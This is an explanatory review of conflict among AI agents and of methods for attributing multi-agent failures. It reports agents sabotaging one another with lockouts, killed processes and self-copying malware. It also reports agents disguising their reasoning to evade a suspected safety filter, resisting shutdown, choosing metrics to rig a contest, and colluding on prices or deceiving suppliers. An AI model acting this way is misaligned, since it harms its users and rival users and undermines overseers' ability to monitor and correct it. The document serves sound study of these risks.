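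A known end encourages attacks because nothing deters an attack in the last round. An agent that expects one then has a reason to attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Of the 80 games with a known end, 60 ended in the first round. Across all versions, 96.3% of GPT-5 games and 32.5% of Sonnet games ended in an attack.

Attacks were less common when agents could send each other messages, even though the messages weren't binding. The content of the messages can't explain most of this drop, because agents could read them only from the second round on, and the number of games with a first-round attack still fell from 51 to 33. The prospect of communicating, or the changed instructions, may have made the agents more cooperative.

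### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes war games in which language models that are now old led invented nations. The models tended to escalate, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action from a list of 30 that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious actions.

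At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

The rules of the game gave the models a strong reason to escalate. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss. Payne's results are therefore weak evidence on whether models miss deals that would benefit both sides, because few such deals were available to a player trying to win.

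League and Dawson (2026) got different results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which used a game without a fixed list of moves. The AI players set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They avoided war, and did so again when the experimenters gave one country extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the experimenters instead told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game, rather than the models' dispositions, cause escalation. They acknowledge that a few runs of each version can't settle the question.

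Models also rarely recommend nuclear weapons when advising on a single decision. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, every model recommended using them in under 2% of its answers, though models recommended threatening to use them in up to 22%. Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions each, so if each decision independently carried even a 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it.

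### Whether the models are playing a role

A model in a war game may be writing what a leader in a Cold War story would do. Payne's instructions encourage this by describing one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing "my role as aggressor" and the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again.

Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, so the Cold War setting can't have determined their choices. But the models could all have been playing a role suggested by the setting, each in a different way. Chupilkin's game has less of this problem because its players are just "Agent A" and "Agent B", though they still have to choose whether to "attack".

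Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that language models may both choose the actions in a war game and decide the outcomes. The model's wording then shapes the simulated world as well as the players' behaviour. Matlin argues against basing policy or crisis decisions on such games without an auditable case that they are safe to use, but supports using them to expose faults in AI agents.

The role-playing objection is a good reason not to predict wars from these experiments. It is less reassuring about agents at work, because their instructions also give them a role and a goal. An owner who tells an agent to get its way does much the same as League and Dawson did when they told one country to settle the dispute on its own terms. Agents with such instructions can still make deals. In one of Anthropic's experiments, some agents with incompatible orders reached truces.

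## How incompatible instructions turn into sabotage

Unlike the leaders in the war games, agents that share a server may not know they have an opponent. They may notice only that their work keeps disappearing. Programs were undoing one another's work this way long before language models could run as agents.

### Bots that undid each other's edits

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, simple programs that do repetitive editing such as repairing links and removing vandalism. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often bots reverted one another (undid an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article) in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, compared with an average of 3 for human editors. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically about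 a month apart.

These averages exaggerate how prone bots were to conflict, because bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought the conflicts probably arose because volunteers create and run bots individually, with no formal way to coordinate with other owners. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, which have slightly different naming rules.

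Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that most of these reverts weren't disagreements. If one person renames an article and another later restores the old name, bots update the links both times, and the second update counts as a revert of the first. Similarly, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes it when the lock expires. The largest burst of reverts between bots came in March 2013, when a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Addbot was deleting links that a new central database had made redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved the job in advance.

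To estimate how many reverts between bots were real fights, Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by the bots' edit summaries, then checked samples. In English Wikipedia articles, 94% of these reverts were routine work on redirects and links between languages, and 1.39% were identified as fights. Geiger and Halfaker may have missed some fights, but across all seven language editions they studied, identified fights, unclassified reverts and edits described as a "revert" in the summary together made up only 3.5% of the reverts.

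Most of the real fights between bots began with an oversight. Mathbot wrote the links in its lists of mathematicians in a long form, and FrescoBot shortened them. The two reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, although their developers did not disagree about what the bots should do. In another case, an administrator told one bot to move articles about Super Nintendo games into a new category but forgot to update the page that a second bot followed, so the second bot moved them all back.

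A third fight shows the weakness of relying on edit summaries. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the pair exchanged 396 reverts. CyberBot II kept reporting in its edit summaries that it was rescuing sources.

*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) keeps the original interpretation. It attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing instructions and describes pairs that reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. The Mathbot case fits that description, so the dispute is mostly about how common such conflicts were. Geiger and Halfaker have stronger evidence on their frequency because they examined what the edits did.

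When a Wikipedia bot's edit is undone, the bot makes the edit again on its next visit. It doesn't check why the edit was undone, and it has no other way to protect it. An agent that runs on a language model can form a theory about who undid its work and act on that theory.

### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave such agents incompatible instructions. It placed three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and had them all work on the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, on a fourth machine. The backend was written in Python, and Anthropic told one agent to migrate it to Go, one to Rust and one to TypeScript. None initially knew about the others. The experimenters observed the agents for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

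The backend could end up in only one agent's language. Each time an agent deployed its own version, it replaced the others' versions, so the agents kept finding changes they hadn't made. A misunderstanding would explain these changes as well as an attack would, but with every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

The agents then protected their own work and sabotaged the other agents' work. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of accounts and planted malicious software, some of which could copy itself. Some agents also disguised their work as another agent's, which makes it harder to tell whose agent did what.

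The agents were wrong at first to believe the others were hostile, but acting on that belief soon made it true. Suppose the Go agent, to defend its work, sets up a program that restores its version whenever that version disappears. The Rust agent sees its own version vanish again within seconds, takes this as proof of an attack, and does something worse in return. Both agents are now obstructing each other on purpose, and neither can tell from the other's latest actions that the dispute began with two ordinary instructions.

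Some agents saw that the others might have a legitimate job to do. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking away the others' access, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would leave the service unusable. Asking a person which language to use would have avoided both the harm and the struggle.

### How the fights ended

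Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining runs were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in about 118 of 120 runs (98%). Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours.

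Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that the others were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their malicious software and asked for a person to step in. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent locked the others out, then restored their access and joined a truce. Those runs count as truces, even though one agent had already won by force. The more capable models weren't always gentler before the runs ended, and they could take forceful action sooner.

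A test of agents working alone also suggests that Mythos 5 is better at ending a conflict than at avoiding reckless actions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, researchers collected coding sessions in which Claude models had done something destructive without permission. They cut each session off just before that point and let different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code. The researchers had chosen sessions that invited such behaviour, which they flagged in only 1% to 2% of sessions.

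Anthropic suspects that truces depend partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do, and says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this factor, because Anthropic reports no version in which the agents knew about one another's instructions from the start. We therefore can't tell how much of the sabotage came from the agents' mistaken belief that the others were hostile and how much came from the instructions themselves. Correcting the belief wouldn't make Go and Rust compatible, but each agent would then know that the dispute was for the people who gave the instructions to settle.

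### A contest that the users never entered

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by agreeing to measure how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. In the run that Anthropic describes, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the other agents but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the backend, which meant abandoning their users' instructions.

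One of the three users got the language they had asked for and two didn't, the same result as if the Rust agent had locked the other agents out. The contest did less damage than a fight would have, and merit partly determined the winner, but the other two users lost under a rule they had never accepted.

The contest may also have measured the wrong thing. Suppose the third user had asked for TypeScript because the people who maintain the backend don't know Rust. A speed test leaves that out, and an agent whose instructions name only the language can't raise it. In other runs, the agents stopped and asked a person to decide, who could find out the users' reasons. Both outcomes count as a truce, so the 98% figure doesn't show how often the agents served their users well.

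No agent could have done better for all three users, because only one instruction could be carried out. A losing agent may well do best to give way, provided it tells its user before the decision becomes hard to reverse. But the losing agents had no permission to make their users' instructions depend on the result.

Agents that defer too easily to other agents create another danger. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson asks how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one that a group of agents gives it. In his main example, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test and left messages for one another. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a lead agent helped make them defer to other agents.

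An agent that never yields may sabotage its neighbours. But developers can't end these fights just by making agents more agreeable, because an agent that always yields may join its neighbours in something its user would have forbidden. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance these risks.

### A clash that nobody planned

The agents in the migration experiment fought because they had incompatible orders, but Mythos 5 agents have also fought without such orders. The system card describes one incident that Anthropic found before release, when it used automated tools to monitor most of its staff's use of the model.

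Anthropic set agents to work on mathematics problems. A fault in the surrounding software caused some of them to start in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of the agents shut down others that shared their resources, and they tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some disguised their programs or launched decoys.

These agents also misjudged why their programs kept stopping, but they didn't blame a rival. Some assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting them down when it found certain words, so they decided to disguise their vocabulary. This couldn't protect them from the other agents, but it could have made their own reasoning harder for people to monitor. A fault in a directory setting might therefore have weakened an unrelated safeguard.

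This incident resembles the ticket company's collision over bugs on Monday more than its contest over servers on Tuesday. Solving one mathematics problem doesn't prevent anyone from solving another, and a separate directory and request allowance for each agent would have removed the reason to fight. Sabotage therefore doesn't require incompatible instructions. It may be enough that an agent finds its work interrupted, misreads the cause and has the means to strike back.

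Anthropic calls such incidents very rare. A single case can't show how often they happen, particularly as the monitoring covered internal use and found only what the automated tools could detect. But nobody set up this case to provoke a conflict, so it is useful evidence alongside an experiment that was designed to provoke one.

### Rivals in the vending business

Agents can come into conflict without misreading one another's motives if their instructions make them rivals. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. According to their prompt, all but the most profitable agents will be shut down.

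Anthropic reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but its rate of collusion was still more than double after accounting for that. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies in order to control the competitor's prices. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". However, it refused to commit insurance fraud, even under pressure.

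According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, a later model, Opus 5, coordinated prices and broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three newer models colluded, though four games are too few to show that collusion has stopped. All three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it hadn't paid for, won three of the games.

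If the truces that Opus 5 broke were agreements to keep prices up, breaking them hurt its rivals but may have helped customers. In a separate pricing game, Anthropic found that agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a direct channel, agents matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Claude agents fought over a backend, but related agents acting as sellers stopped competing on price almost at once. The stakes explain much of the difference. Every seller gains from a higher price, which customers pay, while a backend in one language leaves two of the three agents with nothing. As in the bargaining model, a dispute is harder to settle when the stake can't be divided.

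Training matters too. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced the lies, cartels and threats of earlier Claude models in the Arena to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This counts against the idea that agents become ruthless simply because they become more capable. But an agent without such training may be easier for others to exploit.

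### Whether the experiment was too artificial

The migration experiment didn't surprise the security specialists who commented on it. In TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, recommended giving agents only the permissions they need and having people approve sensitive actions. On this view, the experiment mainly shows what happens when agents have too much access.

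Wide access made the fights worse. The Mythos Preview agent that considered removing the others' access had that option only because it had full control of the machine. But narrower permissions wouldn't have reconciled the instructions. Three agents that could only install their own versions would still have replaced one another's work, much as Mathbot and FrescoBot did for two and a half years. Agents can also get round restrictions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did so to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored.

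Each run also used three copies of one model, and all the models came from the same developer. In practice, agents that meet on a server may run different models, so the results may not apply to them. A truce required everyone's agreement, so a Mythos 5 agent might not get one from two Opus 4.6 agents that kept fighting. Being alike may have helped the Mythos 5 agents reach the same conclusion at about the same time, but it can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, Anthropic saw them all settle on the same strategy and then all defect at once.

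The models might also have suspected that they were in a test. When prompted, Mythos 5 can often tell an evaluation from real use. Anthropic tried to suppress that awareness in other tests and saw no dramatic change in behaviour, which somewhat eases the concern that suspicion of a test led to the truces. In the Arena, knowing that the world was simulated seems to have made Fable 5 behave worse. It reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Suspicion of a test could therefore have increased the sabotage as easily as the truces.

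Anthropic says that a behaviour it had observed in real-world deployment inspired the experiment. That is a reason to take the problem seriously, despite the obvious objection that no sensible company would order the same migration in three languages. But Anthropic's statement gives no details of what the agents did or how often, so we can't use it to estimate how common such fights are. We can't use the experiment for that either, because every run began with incompatible instructions.

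People can give agents incompatible orders by accident. The administrator who updated one Wikipedia bot and forgot the other did this, and a manager who changes a migration plan from Go to Rust could do the same by telling only one of two agents. The second bot's developer noticed the mistake and corrected it, but people may have less time to notice when the agents can lock each other out within hours.

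## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

When agents have locked one another out of a server, the people who restore it need to know which agent to change and which of its actions started the problem. They have to search the trace for this, and it may run to thousands of steps. Researchers call this search failure attribution. Its goal is to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. This is more specific than a category from MAST, the list of 14 kinds of failure, so an engineer can go to that step and see what the agent did.

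### The earliest correction that would have saved the run

Most work on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025). An agent's action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, and continuing the run from there, leads to success. A run can contain several decisive errors. The earliest one marks the decisive step, and the agent that made it is the responsible agent.

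In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that follows when someone corrects step i. For a failed run, the decisive step is

i* = min { i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }.

Errors at step 3 and step 30 can both meet the condition. Choosing the earliest such step is only a convention, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts to match existing labels. The usual formulation also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. This suits a team with a fixed procedure better than the ticket company's agents, which may act at the same time.

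Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and called the dataset Who&When. In 126 of the runs, a program called Captain-Agent assembled a team for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a fixed team that people designed. Experts labeled each run by reading its trace and judging which correction would have made the run succeed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *DoVer* that these experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

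### Three ways for a model to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time, decides after each whether the decisive error has just occurred, and stops when it decides that it has. In the third, a binary search, the model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left.

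The costs differ a lot. Suppose a trace has 64 steps of equal length and the error is at step 40.

| Method | Questions to the model | Text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 1 | 64 steps |
| Step by step | 40 | 820 steps |
| Halving | 6 | 126 steps |

Reading step by step takes the most compute because the model rereads everything so far at each step. For a 40-step log, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 steps in total.

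Each method also has a weakness. A model that reads everything at once can miss details in a long text. A model that reads step by step can raise a false alarm before it reaches the error. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, it has a 45% chance of getting through the first 39 without a false alarm. A model that searches by repeatedly halving the steps can't correct a wrong choice of half. If each of the six choices is right 80% of the time, the search ends at the right step 26% of the time. The first choice may be the hardest, since an early error and its later symptoms can lie in different halves.

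Reading the whole trace was the best method for finding the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was the best for finding the step, but was right only 14.2% of the time. These figures are averages over both kinds of system, and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. Agents are easier to identify partly because there are fewer of them. A random guess is right a quarter of the time among four agents, but less than 2% of the time among 64 steps.

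A fixed guess, made without reading the trace, can match these step scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for the teams that Captain-Agent assembled. For Magentic-One, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, while the best of the original methods scored 8.8%.

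The prompt was part of the problem. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the guidance the annotators had followed, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs rose from 6% to 24%.

### One invented number and three possible culprits

Even a reader who finds every mistake in a trace needs a rule for deciding which one to count as the cause of the failure. Suppose the ticket company uses a team of agents to put concerts on sale.

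| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks how many people a concert hall holds |
| 2 | Researcher | Searches the web |
| 3 | Researcher | Opens the hall's website, which doesn't give the number |
| 4 | Researcher | Reports 5,000 seats, a number it has made up |
| 5 | Planner | Drafts a listing with 5,000 tickets |
| 6 | Checker | Approves the listing without comparing the number with a source |
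| 7 | Seller | Puts the tickets on sale |

The hall holds 3,000. The tickets sell out within minutes, and 2,000 buyers have no seat.

Correcting either step 4 or step 6 would have saved the run. At step 4, the researcher would have reported that it had found no number, and the planner could have asked the hall. Under the definition behind Who&When, the earlier step counts as the cause of the failure, so the researcher is the responsible agent.

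*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure to the earliest point at which it becomes inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. A run can still recover from a mistake as long as a later agent has the job of catching it. By this rule, the checker is to blame, because the run could have recovered from the researcher's invention until the checker let it through.

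A stricter reading of "inevitable" leads to a third culprit. After step 6, the seller could still have held back the listing, and only the sale made the mistake irreversible. Naagarajan and Streif use a rule of this kind for agents that change a database, looking for the first change after which the correct actions can no longer produce the right result. Here that is step 7, so the rule would identify the seller, which did exactly what it was told. Chen and colleagues' formula could give the same answer, because it requires every possible continuation to fail and, unlike their explanation, doesn't mention roles.

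The choice of rule should depend on what the engineers want to fix. If the researcher keeps inventing facts, they should examine step 4. Step 6 matters more if the company wants to stop invented facts from any agent before they reach customers. But under the rule that blames the checker, the researcher gets no blame, and the rule works only where someone has decided which agent must check what.

An investigator can also be marked wrong because it uses a different rule from the annotators to choose the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on runs of an airline's customer service agent, which in most cases gave up before finishing. They labelled the step where the agent gave up as decisive. Mistral-Small-24B named that step 41% of the time, and 85% of the time when the prompt explained the labelling rule. With a different customer service agent, the same explanation raised its accuracy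 from 5% to 31%.

### Experts who blame different steps

People disagree about which steps caused a failure even when they have the same trace and instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 traces from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One. A Magentic-One trace took each expert about 31 minutes. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

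Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how the agents should have worked. One expert may expect a team to search the web before writing code, and so blame the agent that started with code. Another may find that order acceptable and blame a later step.

Therefore, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, instead of choosing one right answer. They then prompt a model three times, rank the steps by how often they appear in its answers, and compare the two rankings. A perfect match scores 1, and agreement at the top of the ranking counts most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One traces and 0.79 on the Captain-Agent traces, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining the answers of three different models raised the scores slightly, to up to 0.50 and 0.82.

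In and colleagues conclude that earlier scores were low because the tests were flawed, not because the models were incapable, but their results support only part of this conclusion. A ranking score can't be compared directly with the share of correct answers. Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that all their answers are right, since someone reading 33 steps of conversation may miss an error. Rerunning the traces with corrections could distinguish reasonable disagreement from missed errors, but In and colleagues relied on the experts' judgement alone.

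Ma and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the labels are part of the problem. They reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine of the 14, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. Five involved a mistake that two agents shared. In one of these five, the agent in charge told a web-browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven of the 14, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

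GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Better labels would raise its measured accuracy considerably, but it still missed almost half of the clear cases.

### More complete traces and trained investigators

Who&When records what the agents wrote, but not all of the input they received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with the full input to each step, the results from tools, and a description of the system. The runs came from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, so the researchers treated its parts as separate components.

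Chen and colleagues' best method for reading a finished trace gave GPT-4o tools for looking up individual steps. It identified the right agent or component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the task's correct result, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have, these figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Reading the whole trace at once worked better than reading it step by step, whereas the earlier result favored step-by-step reading for identifying the step. Chen and colleagues suspect that their longer traces overloaded the model when it read step by step, because it had to reread a growing text.

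In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model specifically to identify the agent and step that caused a failure. It handles the steps before and after a suspected error separately, because earlier steps help show whether the action was wrong and later ones show the damage. It also builds a profile of each agent from that agent's own steps, then uses the profile to judge each step again.

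| Traces | Investigator | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| Who&When | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's estimates | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o with lookup tools | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TracerTraj | ASCon alone | 81.0% | 63.3% |

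ASCon scored high on TracerTraj, which contains the kind of data it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on Who&When, where it had no further training. Its estimates still helped a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With them, DeepSeek found the right step 43.5% of the time, more than the two models' separate scores added together (42.4%), so in some cases the pair found a step that neither had put first on its own. This was possible because DeepSeek received ASCon's probabilities for the steps and agents and could choose a candidate that ASCon had ranked lower.

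Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published step accuracy on Who&When is 52% for the teams that Captain-Agent assembled and 28% for Magentic-One, well above the 16% and 12% from always naming the first or last step.

Newer datasets avoid some disputes over labels by introducing errors deliberately. *AgenTracer*, the source of TracerTraj, labels failures by rerunning traces and inserting faults. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the step containing the error is known. According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), attribution is nearly saturated on this dataset's single-agent runs, which leaves the multi-agent runs as the harder test.

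An inserted error may still be easier to find than a natural one, especially if it looks out of place in a run that had been going well. There can also be more than one acceptable answer about what caused the failure, as *DeFA* (2026) reports for some traces in *Who&When Pro*.

### Changing one step and running the trace again

An investigator who only reads a trace has to guess what would have happened after a correction. If the agents and their software are still available, the investigator can make the correction and run the agents again. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attribution requires such a test.

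Ma and colleagues automated the procedure in a system called DoVer, which divides a trace into attempts wherever the team made a new plan. For each attempt, a model identifies a step that may be faulty and writes a correction, which is either a clearer instruction to another agent or a better plan. DoVer then restores the state before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue.

DoVer turned 18% of Magentic-One's failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It did the same for 49% of a different agent team's failed attempts at mathematics problems. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of its hypotheses about what caused a failure and left the rest undecided. A failed rerun counts against a hypothesis only if the agents carried out the change being tested. If a researcher agent ignores an instruction to cite its source, the rerun doesn't show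 whether citing it would have helped.

A successful rerun shows that the change was enough to save the run, but other changes might have saved it too. In the concert example, correcting either the researcher or the checker would work. Ma and colleagues found that several changes could each repair the same real failure. *ReplayRCA* (2026) therefore credits a diagnosis if it leads to a repair that works, even if that repair isn't made at the earliest cause.

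The result of a rerun is harder to interpret because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so agents may act differently from the same starting point. Suppose an engineer corrects the researcher's number and the rerun succeeds. It might have succeeded without the correction, because the checker might have caught the false number the second time. *ReplayRCA* cites a dataset in which rerunning failures without guidance repaired 6.90% of them.

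The remedy is a control group, as in a medical trial. The engineer reruns the trace several times with the changed action and several times with the original one, then subtracts the success rates:

effect of the change = P(success with the changed action) − P(success with the original action).

Suppose 6 of 10 changed runs succeed, compared with 4 of 10 unchanged runs. The estimated effect is 0.2, but the evidence is weak. If every run had a 50% chance of success regardless of the change, two groups of ten would differ by at least two successes about half the time. With 100 runs in each group, a gap as large as 60 to 40 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, the engineer would then need 200 runs to test one step, and a long trace contains many steps that could have caused the failure.

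*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles chance differently, by having the agent choose its action at a step again under the same conditions and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Nobody needs to write the correct action, but the method can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the researcher always invents a number when it can't find one, letting it choose again changes nothing, so step 4 looks harmless.

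Another way to limit the effect of chance is to stop the rerun early. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that full reruns are costly and hard to interpret, because later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Chen and colleagues tested up to three suspects per trace and checked whether the agents behaved as expected over only the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, while agent accuracy barely changed. The short window reduces noise, but it tests whether the agents' behaviour improved briefly, not whether the whole run would have succeeded, as the original definition requires.

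A rerun also needs the same surroundings. Websites change, and a company can't take back tickets from customers to repeat an experiment. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed situations are close enough to the original to support later analysis. To rerun the ticket company's Saturday outage, the engineers would need copies of the servers and the database, and simulated customers arriving at the same rate as the real ones.

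### Why the search can end without a culprit

Causal attribution can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to spot, or because no step was decisive. The experiments give some idea of how much difficulty each problem causes.

Missing records can change who gets blamed for a failure, as well as make the verdict less certain. If the checker's prompt included the listing but not the researcher's sources, the checker had nothing to compare the number with, and the fault may lie with whoever designed the handover. A log of only the agents' outputs wouldn't reveal this. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from such a log. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system from their own traces, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent and from 30% to 17% in identifying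 the step.

The decisive step can be hard to find even in a complete trace. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can continue after a bad decision, and the consequences may appear many steps later. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that an error can spread from agent to agent until its source is obscure. Chen and colleagues' results for Magentic-One fit this account. The investigating model found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the trace, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Many early errors were in planning, such as giving a subtask to the wrong agent, and looked like mistakes only after the work had gone wrong.

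Better models may reduce that problem, but some failures have no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. By replaying the runs, they could confirm in only 66 cases (11%) that an action had made the right result impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task. The step labelled as the cause is then the one where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time.

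The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step ranged from 0% to 87% across agents and tasks, so the 11% figure isn't a general estimate. These tests involved one agent at a time. Groups of agents can also fail without a decisive step, but for other reasons.

One reason is that a run can contain two independent errors. Suppose the researcher invents both the date of the concert and the size of the hall. Correcting only the hall size still leaves customers with the wrong date, and correcting only the date still leaves 2,000 people without seats. If the checker misses both errors each time, neither of the researcher's mistakes meets the definition of a decisive error. Traces with several errors are common. In the TRAIL dataset, which Naagarajan and Streif analysed, 81% of 143 traces had more than one marked error, and the average was four. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*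 (2026) therefore predicts a set of steps instead of a single one.

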